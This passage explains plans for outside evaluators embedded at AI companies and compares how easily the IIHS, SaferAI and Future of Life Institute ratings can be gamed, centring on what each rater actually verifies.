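Outside evaluators embedded at AI companies could give outsiders the closest view, because they would be there every day and could see what happens between formal audits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. How much the evaluators can find out will depend on who chooses them, what they can see, and whether they can publish without the company's permission. If either company wrote its pledge into its safety framework, California could fine the company for breaking it.

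### Four questions to ask about any rating

A reader can judge how easy a rating is to game by asking what is public, who supplies the evidence, what the rater verifies and what the consequences of a false claim are. The table applies these questions to one rating of cars and two of AI developers.

| Question | IIHS crash ratings | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public? | How it runs and scores each test | Every criterion, weight and reason | The indicators and evidence, but not the weights within each domain |
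| Who supplies the evidence? | IIHS, by crashing cars | The developers, in their frameworks | Mostly the developers, plus benchmark results and press reports |
| What does the rater verify? | How the car performs | That the framework contains the promise | Little of what companies say about their internal practices |
| What does a false claim cost? | The car still has to pass the test | No points, unless the rater changes its method | Points and reputation, if someone finds out |

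What the rater verifies matters most. If it verifies only documents, a high score shows only that the company writes good documents, however much of the rubric is public. If it checks actual practice, it also matters whether the company knew in advance which part the rater would check.
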